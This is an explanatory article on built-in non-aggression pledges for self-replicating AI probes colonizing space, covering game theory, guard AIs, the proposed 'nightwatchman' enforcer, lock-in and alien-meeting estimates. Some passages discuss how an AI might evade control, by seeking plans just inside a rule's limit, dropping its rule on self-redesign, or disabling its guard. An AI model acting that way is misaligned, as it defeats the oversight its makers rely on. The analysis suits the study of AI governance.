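# Non-aggression commitments in self-replicating AI sent to colonize space

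## Self-replicating AI colonization and why its promises are hard to check

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the rock, metal and gas it finds where it lands. Writers on spaceflight often call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the late 1940s that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. As the website Centauri Dreams recounts, the physicist Frank Tipler pointed out in 1980 that a civilization would need to pay for only a few probes, enough to be sure that one of them copies itself, and the descendants would reach the rest of the galaxy's stars at no further expense. A *seed* is a probe of this kind, run by an AI, that can settle a star system and send out further copies. A *colony* is whatever society or machinery the seed builds there.

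*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites an early warning from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that unconstrained replicators could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, and that advanced civilizations might refuse to build them. A milder remedy is for the makers of a seed to build in a rule, the *pledge*, never to attack other colonies or civilizations. Hardly anyone has written about this exact proposal. The engineering below comes from work on space expansion, while most of the reasoning about promises comes from general game theory and is applied here to the pledge.

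### From one probe to many

Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. The fullest early description is the engineer Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), which starts from an existing British design for a fusion-powered starship and works through a complete replication cycle.

The probe leaves from orbit around Jupiter with a mass of about 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. Its engines burn for four years and bring it to 12% of the speed of light. It coasts for 43 years to Barnard's star and brakes for about four more. It then orbits a small moon of a giant planet and drops a 443-tonne package to the surface. Freitas calls this package SEED, a narrower use of the word than the one above. Robot miners dig ore, chemical plants refine it, and balloon factories in the giant planet's atmosphere collect fusion fuel. Over 500 years the package grows into a factory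 of 346,000 tonnes. The factory spends another 500 years building a starship, which leaves for another star, and then starts on the next one.

More recent designs are smaller and less complete. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) sketches a craft of under 100 kilograms that could copy about 70% of its own mass with current or near-term technology. It would bring its microchips from Earth because making them on an asteroid is too hard. As long as the computers come from Earth, the makers can limit how many there are and what is in them. A fully self-replicating seed makes its own computers, so each generation also has to copy any non-aggression rule the first one carried. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes the general design problem as making the AI capable enough to run the whole replication cycle while constraining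 it from doing harm.

### How far and how cheaply

The standard estimate of what seeds could reach is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked whether humanity could send replicators to every galaxy still within reach in an expanding universe. In their plan, automated machinery first takes Mercury apart and turns it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which they calculate would take about 31 years. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as long lines of electromagnets, that fire the probes straight at their target galaxies. Each probe coasts, brakes with a rocket, lands, copies itself and launches a second wave at the stars of its new galaxy.

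Braking sets the size of the probe. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed $\Delta v$ that a rocket can shed:

$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $m_0$ is the mass before braking, $m_1$ is the mass that remains, and $I_{sp}$ is effectively the exhaust speed. Armstrong and Sandberg put $I_{sp}/c$ at about 0.04 for a fission rocket. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a starting mass about a million times the final one, so landing a 30-gram replicator takes about 31 tonnes of rocket. They worked out three versions and calculated how long the swarm would need to collect the launch energy for each.

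| Braking rocket | Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Collecting time, 30-gram replicator | Collecting time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

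Armstrong and Sandberg's figures estimate what is feasible, using a method they call exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They say they do not expect colonization to happen in exactly this way. They consider their weakest assumptions to be the efficiency of the rockets and the thinness of intergalactic dust. If there were ten times as many of the larger dust grains, probes would struggle to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours. The 30-gram figure is also questionable. It adds an allowance for a computer and manipulator arms to an analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a factory for acorns. The 500-tonne figure is roughly the mass of Freitas's design. Using it instead of 30 grams raises the energy required about 17 million times, but the total is still less than 12,000 years of the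 Sun's output.

Others expect much slower travel, at least at first. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* reports the physicist Gregory Matloff's estimates that an advanced solar sail would take about 1,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri and a nuclear-electric craft would take 6,550. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, thinks a tenth of the speed of light is plausibly achievable within a few decades.

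Civilizations might also choose not to send self-replicating AI at all. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that a civilization would learn little new science by visiting billions of stars, and that making a vast number of intelligent devices may be dangerous. But if one exception is enough to cause the harm, the reluctance of most civilizations gives little protection. In Kipping's model, launches become possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and the probes spread at a tenth of light speed, leaving no habitable worlds. With one launch per million galaxies, the probes would have filled half the universe by now.

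### Why nobody can call a seed back

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.25 light-years away, so a question sent there and its answer take 8.5 years. For the Andromeda galaxy, the exchange takes about 5 million years. Using a slower probe would not shorten the delay, because the messages already travel at the speed of light. Hein and Baxter (2018) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that a probe at another star has to decide for itself, whereas today's space probes mostly stop and wait for orders when they meet something new.

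Recall fails for a more mechanical reason. If the makers change their minds one year after launching a seed at 99% of the speed of light, their radio order takes 99 years to catch up. At half the speed of light, the order takes only one year, but the seed still cannot return, because in Armstrong and Sandberg's design the launcher supplies all the speed and the probe carries just enough rocket to stop. The makers also cannot control the copies by cutting off funding, since, as Tipler observed, the copies cost them nothing.

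The makers would still have some influence by radio. Tipler remarked, in a passage quoted in the book chapter *More Recent Developments*, that a von Neumann machine can receive instructions by radio after it arrives, and Hein and Baxter imagine transmitting a whole new AI to a distant probe. This influence could matter at nearby stars. A factory near Proxima that took Freitas's 500 years to build would leave time for nearly 60 exchanges with Earth. But the makers could only advise, not enforce, and everything they learned about the colony would come from the colony itself. If the makers can correct the seed's rules from afar, then they, or anyone who steals their codes, can also delete the rule against attacking. If the seed ignores all later orders, no one can use them to tamper with the pledge, but the makers can't correct its mistakes either.

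So rules should be set before launch. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast said that all humans still live on or just above one planet, but their descendants will one day be too spread out to coordinate, so people might want to agree beforehand on what should apply to all of them.

### Commitment, credibility and verification

Suppose a guest drives to a party, plans to drink, and hands the host the car keys. This is a *commitment*, a step taken now that removes a later choice or makes it less attractive. The commitment is *credible* if the other guests have good reason to expect the driver to keep it. *Verification* means inspecting whether the promise really binds, here by searching the driver's pockets for a spare key.

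A commitment can be binding without anyone else knowing about it, and people can believe a commitment that is worthless. A long record of good behavior can also be reason enough to trust someone without an inspection. Makers of a self-replicating seed can bind it as firmly as they like, by any of several designs (one proposal puts a superintelligent enforcer, the "nightwatchman", on every probe). But the parties they need to convince may be in another galaxy, unable to inspect the probes and with no record of the makers' past behavior.

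### Two games

The importance of others believing the pledge depends on what each side stands to gain. Game theorists use small tables to distinguish two cases. In the tables below, two colonies each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists the first colony's payoff, then the second's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is named after two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

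| Prisoner's dilemma | Other keeps the peace | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Consider a game in which two neighbours each choose to attack or stay peaceful. If one stays peaceful, the other scores 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If one attacks, the other scores 1 by attacking back and 0 by staying peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stayed peaceful. Ellery applies this game to first contact. He argues that two civilizations that meet once and know nothing of each other's behaviour are driven to the strategy of the *berserker*, a self-replicating machine that seeks out and destroys other civilizations.

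In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | Other keeps the peace | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each colony does best to keep the peace if the other does, and attacks only out of fear that the other will attack. Suppose the first colony thinks the other will keep the peace with probability $p$. Peace is then worth $4p$ on average and attack $3p + 2(1-p)$, so peace is the better choice when $p$ exceeds two thirds. Armstrong and Sandberg describe this kind of situation without naming it. They suggest that each civilization might be willing to leave the universe uncolonized but still seize it first for fear that another will.

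A pledge removes the option to attack, the bottom row of the table, for the colony that carries it. In the stag hunt, one pledge is enough for peace if the other side believes it, because a neighbour who is sure of peace does best by keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a believed pledge from only one side encourages an attack, because the neighbour can attack safely and collect 5. Only two pledges, each conditional on the other, raise both colonies' payoffs from 1 to 3, and each side then needs a way to tell that the other's pledge is real. Ellery's grim conclusion therefore depends on his choice of game, since peace is still possible in a stag hunt with the same ignorance.

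### Who has to believe it

A pledge has three audiences, which can see very different things. Rival launchers on Earth, the nearest audience, are other states or companies that could send their own seeds. They could in principle examine the hardware and code before launch, but afterward they have only their records of what they examined.

Sister colonies, which grow from the same launch or from other launches out of the solar system, may know the original design in detail because they carry it themselves. But they cannot see whether or how a neighbour has changed its own copy in the thousands of years since. Alien civilizations, if there are any to meet in the far future, would have neither the design nor a shared history with the colony. They could rely only on what they observe from a distance and what the colony chooses to tell them, and a berserker could just as easily send the same messages.

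This leaves two questions about any such pledge: whether it would last through all the copying and the years when nobody can supervise it, and whether anyone who cannot inspect it would have reason to believe it.

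## What a built-in pledge never to attack would consist of

Both questions depend on what the pledge says. A full version could say that no seed, copy of a seed, AI built by a seed or its colony, or inhabitant of a colony may ever attack another colony or civilization, or help anyone else do so. Nobody seems to have proposed this exact wording, but it is roughly what a nervous neighbour would ask for, and leaving out any part would create a loophole.

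The pledge would need to cover the seed, its copies, the inhabitants of its colonies and any AIs those inhabitants build. If it covered only the seed and its copies, a seed could settle a star system, build cities, hand them over to their inhabitants after 300 years and shut down. The inhabitants could then destroy the colony next door without anyone breaking the pledge. If the pledge also covered the inhabitants but not their AIs, they could build a machine to attack for them. The ban on helping others attack stops a colony from giving its weapon designs to a third party that never made the pledge.

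A pledge is harder to guarantee if it also covers the inhabitants. A seed can keep the peace by doing nothing, but guaranteeing that a billion people and their machines will keep it requires something that watches them and is strong enough to stop them. Most of the objections to built-in pledges arise from this requirement.

The makers must also decide whom the pledge protects. The widest version protects everyone, including aliens nobody has met. A version defined in terms of property may protect fewer parties than its makers intend, because colonies from Earth can agree by treaty on who owns which star, but an alien civilization would not be party to that treaty.

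The pledge would need to specify how long it lasts. If it lapses on a known date while the neighbours can still reach each other, each has reason to spend the preceding centuries preparing to strike first. The pledge would also need to define "attack", since a colony could ruin a neighbour without using weapons, by taking all the stars around it.

### Promises, preferences, threats and guards

A built-in pledge never to attack matters only if it holds when a colony would gain by attacking, such as when resources run short or a frightening neighbour moves in. A mere preference for peace may disappear in those conditions, and a colony that has only radioed a promise to its neighbours is still free to use its weapons.

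The pledge restrains the colony that carries it, while deterrence discourages others from attacking by threatening retaliation. A colony can have both only if its pledge allows retaliation.

With outside enforcement, someone else punishes the colony for breaking the rules. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines an extreme case in which a central AI controls distant colonies through guard AIs, which are deliberately simple so that they stay loyal. The central AI places a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, near a colony. The white dwarf's mass is just under about 1.4 Suns, the limit beyond which it would explode. If the colony fails to pay its taxes, the guard drops more mass onto the white dwarf, and the explosion destroys the whole region. Tegmark suggests that physics seems to allow this, but he doesn't recommend it. A colony under such a guard could be peaceful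 purely out of fear, and it would have a strong reason to disable the guard.

### A value, a rule or a guardian

There are at least three ways to build the pledge in. Makers could give the seed a dislike of attacking, to be weighed against its other goals. They could give it a rule that no goal can outweigh. Or they could send along a separate system to stop the colony from attacking. The difference between a value and a rule is easy to write down. Let $U(p)$ be how well a plan $p$ serves the seed's other goals, $A(p)$ the number of attacks in the plan, and $\lambda$ the weight the seed gives to avoiding each one. The seed then chooses its plan by one of these formulas:

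$$\text{value:}\quad \max_p \; U(p) - \lambda A(p) \qquad\qquad \text{rule:}\quad \max_p \; U(p) \;\text{ subject to }\; A(p) = 0$$

If $\lambda$ is 1,000 and conquering a neighbour is worth 1,200, the seed with the value attacks, while the one with the rule does not. The value can also lead to war if $A(p)$ counts attacks by anybody, because the seed will then start one whenever it expects this to prevent two others.

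A rule against attacking has to allow some risk of harm. A probe travelling at half the speed of light always has some tiny chance of hitting an inhabited object, so a rule that allowed none would forbid every launch. But once some risk is allowed, an AI that would gain from conquest has reason to look for plans that stay just inside the limit, and to drop the rule if it ever redesigns itself. An AI that values peace for its own sake has less reason to do either.

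The closest published proposal for such a value comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that humanity should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen". Such an AI would respect the norms of whatever powerful civilizations or other beings dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. The proposal covers aliens from the start, but it is not quite a pledge of peace, because the AI would follow those norms whatever they were. Bostrom admits that humans know little about them.

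He also suggests, perhaps more usefully here, that it could be technically easier to build a superintelligence whose goals need only limited resources than one fully aligned with human wishes. He notes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A seed with the same attitude would gain little from conquest, so even a modest $\lambda$ would keep it peaceful.

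A value or rule inside the seed governs only the seed's own actions. To extend the pledge to the inhabitants, the makers need a guardian, or a seed that acts as one.

### Guardians before 2026

Few earlier proposals resemble a built-in pledge, though older writing on alien contact and interstellar probes may contain others. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) sets out six requirements for governing a galaxy. The governing system must spread at least as fast as the settlers, and nobody must be able to overthrow or avoid it. It must know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering, observe any activity that could lead to either, and have the power to stop it.

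Stone's last requirement is that the system find emerging alien civilizations and either collaborate with them or integrate itself into them. Integration is hard to reconcile with non-aggression, because a civilization that finds a foreign enforcer installing itself in its institutions could fairly call that an attack.

Readers of the essay suggested softer versions. One, posting as Buck, expected that AI monitors would travel with people and enforce the law. Aviel Parrack imagined "servant angels", enforcers with great power but tight limits on how they may use it. Both ideas concern governance in general, and neither reader specified a rule against attacking other colonies.

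### The nightwatchman

The fullest proposal so far began as a passing remark by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In July 2026 the group published AI 2040, a plan that calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look*, 2026). In a supplement on space governance, it suggested that every probe sent to colonize another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the colony from launching probes to seize what belongs to others. The research organization Forethought developed the idea in an essay that August. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else.

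Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment from a distance would fail. If one colony conquers a galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies may not find out and organize a response for millions of years, and each may prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishing to others. The enforcer, or nightwatchman, therefore has to be on each probe and stop attacks before they happen. Its code would contain three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. A ban on attacking other colonies falls mostly under the first rule, so the nightwatchman would enforce more than a non-aggression pledge.

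Forethought would put a nightwatchman on every probe leaving the solar system, though it notes that very slow probes and those that cannot replicate could safely go without one. A nightwatchman sent after a fast probe might never catch up, or might arrive to find a colony strong enough to defeat it. Forethought therefore accepts that launches may have to wait until people have settled the design and the code.

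After arrival, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in the colony. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, and make sure that each new AI either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It or a trusted delegate would probably also need to audit how the colony uses its computers and other resources. Every probe leaving for another star would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, which is how the code would reach the next colony. The nightwatchman would also block launches that broke agreed limits on racing for territory.

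The nightwatchmen would accept changes to the code from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would get the update. But Forethought points out that as the universe expands, distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre. Even within the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across, sending a proposal from one side to the other and getting the votes back would take about 200,000 years. Colonies would spend long periods under different versions of the code, and the most distant would keep whichever version reached them last.

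Forethought also suggests an optional end date for the pledge. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star system and, ideally, once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Waiting for the galaxies to separate would prevent a scramble between them when the pledge lapses, but neighbours in the same galaxy would still be within range of each other. The wait would also be very long. Jelle Donders, commenting on Stone's essay, estimated that the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will be cut off from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years.

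Until then, the nightwatchmen must hardly ever fail. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", which Forethought defines as an expected number of failures far below one across all colonies and all of the future. With $N$ colonies and a chance $q$ that any one nightwatchman ever fails, this means

$$N q \ll 1$$

Forethought writes of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, so the number of colonies, $N$, is at least $10^{15}$. To make even one failure unlikely, each colony's chance of ever failing would have to be far below 1 in $10^{15}$. Forethought concedes that nobody can achieve perfect reliability today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may eventually come close enough. Identical nightwatchmen could also share a design flaw that makes them all fail together.

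The authors support the nightwatchman, but they would probably oppose the whole idea if strong guarantees that it would enforce only its narrow code prove impossible. They expect such guarantees to become possible one day, and they say that no government today deserves this kind of surveillance power. Their condition is reasonable because a nightwatchman that exceeds its remit could do more harm than a colony that breaks a promise. The colony would endanger its neighbours, but the nightwatchman would have its own colony at its mercy, and its copies would hold the same power everywhere else.

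### The lock-in objection

Even a nightwatchman that works perfectly could lock in the wrong rules for billions of years. Forethought calls the proposal a "lock-in event" and warns that a broad code that is hard to change may shut off moral and social progress, while people with bad intentions will find ways around a narrow code or rewrite one that is easy to change. It proposes choosing the code only after long reflection and keeping it short. It argues that the alternatives it considers, such as a wise AI making all the important decisions in every star system, would lock in far more.

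*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes the same defence, with more confidence, of a similar proposal for Earth. It describes a superintelligence that would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and stop countries from claiming parts of space too early. The author thinks it would lock in almost nothing, because its role is limited and the major powers could amend or retire it by consensus. Colonies thousands of light-years apart could not amend or retire a pledge this way, because they could not meet within a day as powers on Earth can.

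Banning war also changes every later negotiation. A reader of the Earth proposal observed that war is today's last resort when talks fail, so if a nightwatchman rules it out, much depends on what replaces it. Without the threat of war, whoever already holds the stars can refuse to bargain.

For this reason, the initial division of space matters as much as the ban. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that AI 2040 envisions people selling their claims to space for assets on Earth, which turns today's wealth into permanent ownership of galaxies. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, and the essay argues that this could mean living about a thousand times longer. It proposes assigning only the first 1,000 light-years now and deciding later about each shell beyond that. The AI 2040 supplement suggests a similar approach, releasing 10%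 of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

A bare pledge never to attack would lock in less than the nightwatchman's full code, since it needs no theory of who should own what. But it would still favour whoever held something when the pledge took effect, because nobody could take it back by force.

### Unconditional, reciprocal and no-first-use pledges

Under the unconditional pledge defined above, the colony never attacks, whatever the other side does. A *reciprocal* pledge protects only those who have made the same pledge. A *no-first-use* pledge forbids a first strike but allows retaliation. The term comes from nuclear policy, where a state promises not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first.

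Suppose two colonies are ten light-years apart and only colony A carries a pledge. Colony B builds a launcher that could send out either seeds or weapons. Later it fires projectiles at colony A at 90% of the speed of light. They take just over 11 years to arrive, while the light from the launch takes 10, so A has about 13 months' warning.

| A's pledge | B has built a launcher | B's projectiles are on their way | The projectiles have hit A |
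|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | A may only prepare its defences | A may shoot down the projectiles but not fire at B | A still may not fire at B |
| **Reciprocal** | A may strike B, which has no pledge | A may strike B | A may strike B |
| **No-first-use** | A may only prepare its defences | Depends on whether a launch counts as an attack | A may strike back |

The unconditional pledge is the simplest to state and to judge. Any attack by A breaks it, so nobody has to establish what B did first. However, B can exploit it.

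The reciprocal pledge gives B a reason to adopt one too. But A will usually be unable to check whether B has, so A's makers have to decide in advance how it treats neighbours it is unsure of. If A assumes they are unbound, the pledge protects almost no one, and certainly no aliens. If A assumes they are bound, the pledge is nearly unconditional until A finds evidence otherwise. Also, if A is bound only when B is, and B only when A is, the terms don't determine whether both are bound or neither is. The makers can avoid this by having the pledge protect anyone who carries the same text.

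The no-first-use pledge keeps the deterrent threat. In this case, it is the only pledge that protects B as long as B doesn't attack and lets A retaliate if B does. But it requires A to judge correctly who attacked whom. If A mistakes a fast-moving piece of debris for a weapon, it can start a war while believing it has kept its pledge. A must also keep weapons ready, and from ten light-years away B may be unable to tell whether they are for retaliation or a first strike.

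Nightwatchmen could make reciprocal pledges more practical. Forethought suggests that people in different star systems could ask their nightwatchmen to monitor and enforce contracts between them. In its example, Earl on Earth makes a bargain with Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who can cheat for 2 million years before Earl finds out. With a nightwatchman at each end, neither could cheat, and two colonies could make a peace treaty binding in the same way. Each colony would have to trust that the other's nightwatchman still works as designed, and the arrangement would not cover an alien civilization, which would have no nightwatchman.

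## When expanding civilizations would first meet

When a colony's non-aggression pledge is first tested depends on whom the colony meets. Colonies descended from Earth could be talking to each other within decades of settling. A meeting with aliens is much harder to date, since nobody has seen any. In the best-known attempt, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled civilizations as spheres that grow through space until they meet, and estimated when humanity's descendants would reach another civilization's border.

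### Two fronts

Suppose two civilizations a distance $D$ apart start expanding at the same time, each at speed $v$. The gap between them closes at $2v$, so they meet after

$$t = \frac{D}{2v}$$

Two civilizations 1 billion light-years apart that start expanding at the same time, each at half the speed of light, would meet after 1 billion years. If one had a head start, the time from when the other started expanding to when they met would be shorter by half the length of the head start.

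Each front can see the other civilization before the two meet. Light from the other's first visible changes reaches the oncoming front after $D/(v+c)$, where $c$ is the speed of light. In this example that is 667 million years, which leaves the two sides another 333 million years to watch each other approach. The warning before an actual attack would be far shorter.

The universe also expands while the fronts move. Hanson and colleagues compare a front to an aeroplane, which keeps its speed relative to the surrounding air. Each newly settled galaxy launches its own probes, so the front keeps a steady speed relative to the galaxies it is passing. But the galaxies further ahead keep receding, and the front takes longer and longer to reach the next one. Kipping writes this as

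$$\frac{d\chi}{dt} = \frac{v}{a(t)}$$

where $\chi$ is distance on a map that stretches along with the universe, and $a(t)$ is the size of the universe compared with today. With standard cosmological values, the correction is small for near neighbours. Civilizations now 1 billion light-years apart would meet about 40 million years later than the simple formula gives. At 10 billion light-years, the meeting takes nearly 16 billion years instead of 10, and beyond about 17 billion light-years, two fronts moving at half the speed of light never meet.

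### The grabby-aliens model

The unknown quantity is $D$, which Hanson and colleagues estimate indirectly. They call a civilization *grabby* if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it holds, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilization displaces it. A grabby civilization also prevents newcomers like humanity from arising inside its territory. They estimate each of their model's three parameters from a different observation.

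One parameter describes how quickly the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time. In 1983 Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life has to pass several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are $n$ of these steps, the chance of finishing them all within a time $T$ is

$$P(T) \propto T^{\,n}$$

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them. Earth's history gives a rough value for $n$, the number of hard steps. On a planet that completes every step, each step and the time left over at the end should on average take equal shares of the habitable period. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion still to come, which suggests about four steps. Life began within about 400 million years, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and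 colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The estimate is loose because it comes from two intervals on one planet.

The current age of the universe gives an estimate of the overall rate at which grabby civilizations appear. If humanity has some chance of becoming grabby soon, then 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang should be a fairly typical time for a grabby civilization to start. The estimate works even if humans never expand, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump, without jumping.

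The paper infers the expansion speed from the absence of visible grabby civilizations. If a civilization started 1 billion light-years away and expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, it would arrive 9 billion years after its light, so many newcomers would have time to arise and see it. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 110 million years after its light, and hardly anyone would live during that interval. Most grabby territories would look much larger than the full moon, and astronomers have seen none, so the paper concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

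Humanity's early appearance is the main reason to think grabby civilizations exist. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some of them by a factor of about 2,000. If their planets can support life, the power law makes those planets far more likely than Earth to produce a civilization, so most civilizations should appear in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life would come after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain humanity's earliness by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises in empty space has to do so before then.

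From these three parameters, they estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) puts that meeting roughly a billion years away. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, 1% of civilizations meet their first neighbour within 19 million years, a quarter within about 490 million, and three quarters within 2.2 billion.

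The galaxy counts assume, only to simplify the calculation, that civilizations stop where they meet and keep what they have. Hanson and colleagues say the two sides might fight or might keep a peaceful border, and their model does not predict which.

A pledge would also protect civilizations that never expand, and a seed could meet one of those before it meets an expanding one. But this looks unlikely within the Milky Way. With six hard steps, non-grabby civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to 1 for even one other civilization to be expected in the galaxy's whole history. For one to be expected alive now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million to 1, assuming each civilization lasts a million years.

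### Estimates without hard steps

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already built a similar model with no hard steps. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, assumes that expanding civilizations appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. On this assumption, humanity is not surprisingly early. If nobody expanded, the average civilization would appear 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, only about a billion years later than humanity did. The share of the universe that is still empty at time $t$ is

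$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right)$$

Here $f(t')$ is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, and $V(t',t)$ is the volume that one starting at time $t'$ has filled by time $t$. The integral is the expected number of civilizations that could have reached a given galaxy by time $t$, and the exponential converts that number into the probability that none has.

Olson modelled 81 scenarios that differ in expansion speed, how often cosmic explosions set life back, and how late humanity arrived compared with other civilizations. In nearly all, the nearest visible expander is at least 250 million light-years away, and in many it is billions of light-years away. A typical scenario has one new expander per billion years in a sphere 5 billion light-years in radius. Olson does not give meeting times, but this rate suggests neighbours a few billion light-years apart. Expanding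 at half the speed of light, they would meet after a few billion years, rather later than in the grabby-aliens model.

In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) agrees that fast expanders are hard to see. Using the appearance rate that makes the date of humanity's appearance most probable, Olson calculates that they would cover 39% of the sky if they expand at a tenth of the speed of light, but less than 0.1% at nine tenths. So the fact that we see no expanding civilizations is good evidence against slow ones but weak evidence against fast ones.

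Kipping's model is simpler still, with a constant launch rate per galaxy, $\lambda$. He adds a rough argument about how full the universe should be. Suppose civilizations like humanity arise in proportion to the launch rate, but only in space that probes have not yet filled. Their number is then proportional to

$$\lambda\, e^{-k\lambda}$$

where $k$ depends on the probes' speed and how long they have been spreading. If launches are very rare, so are civilizations, and if launches are common, there is no empty space for civilizations to arise in. The number peaks at $k\lambda = 1$, when probes have filled about 63% of the universe. This is not far from the 40–50% in the grabby-aliens model, and it needs no hard steps. But it counts in favour of a theory that it predicts more observers, which is a contested way to reason.

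### Is humanity really early?

The deadline argument depends heavily on hard steps, but Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there were none. On a view like this, humans appeared late in Earth's history because the planet took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. Longer-lived planets would then not have an enormous advantage over Earth, and the timing of humanity's appearance would need no special explanation. But intelligent life would also be more common than Carter thought, so this objection gives no reason to expect aliens to be further away or to arrive later.

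*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older hard-steps view partly by arguing that it most simply explains why nobody has seen aliens, since intelligence would arise on only a few lucky planets. This makes the hypothesis attractive but does not show that any particular step was hard.

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) rebuilt the model with more uncertainty about its inputs and found that its estimate of when civilizations would first meet depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, humans should treat themselves as a random draw from all the similar observers who actually exist, while the *self-indication assumption* widens the draw to all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories with many observers like them.

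With self-indication, Cook is almost certain that humanity's descendants could meet many grabby civilizations. One of the best-fitting futures has about 7,000 of them in a volume the size of the observable universe, with the first becoming visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years. With self-sampling, he is about 85% confident that there are none to meet. This is awkward for Hanson and colleagues, who, as Cook points out, implicitly use self-sampling.

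In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Cook's result came largely from his starting assumptions. Cook's three starting estimates for the number of hard steps had medians of 0, 1 and 3. His median for the longest time a planet could stay habitable was about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years. Under Cook's assumptions, humanity hardly looks early, so there is little for a deadline to explain. Cook conceded that his estimate of the number of steps had been naive. But he also ran a simpler calculation, which found that the deadline makes humanity's date less surprising, though not by enough to outweigh how unusual humanity would be if long-lived planets were habitable.

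Both sides agree that it would help to know whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If astronomers became certain that they can, Cook's self-sampling result would reverse, and aliens would become likely.

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) raise a more general worry. The grabby-aliens model puts humanity in one of the remaining empty parts of a universe that is filling up, which they see as in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere. The usual reply is that new civilizations can arise only in the empty parts, so they will always find themselves in one, however rare those parts are.

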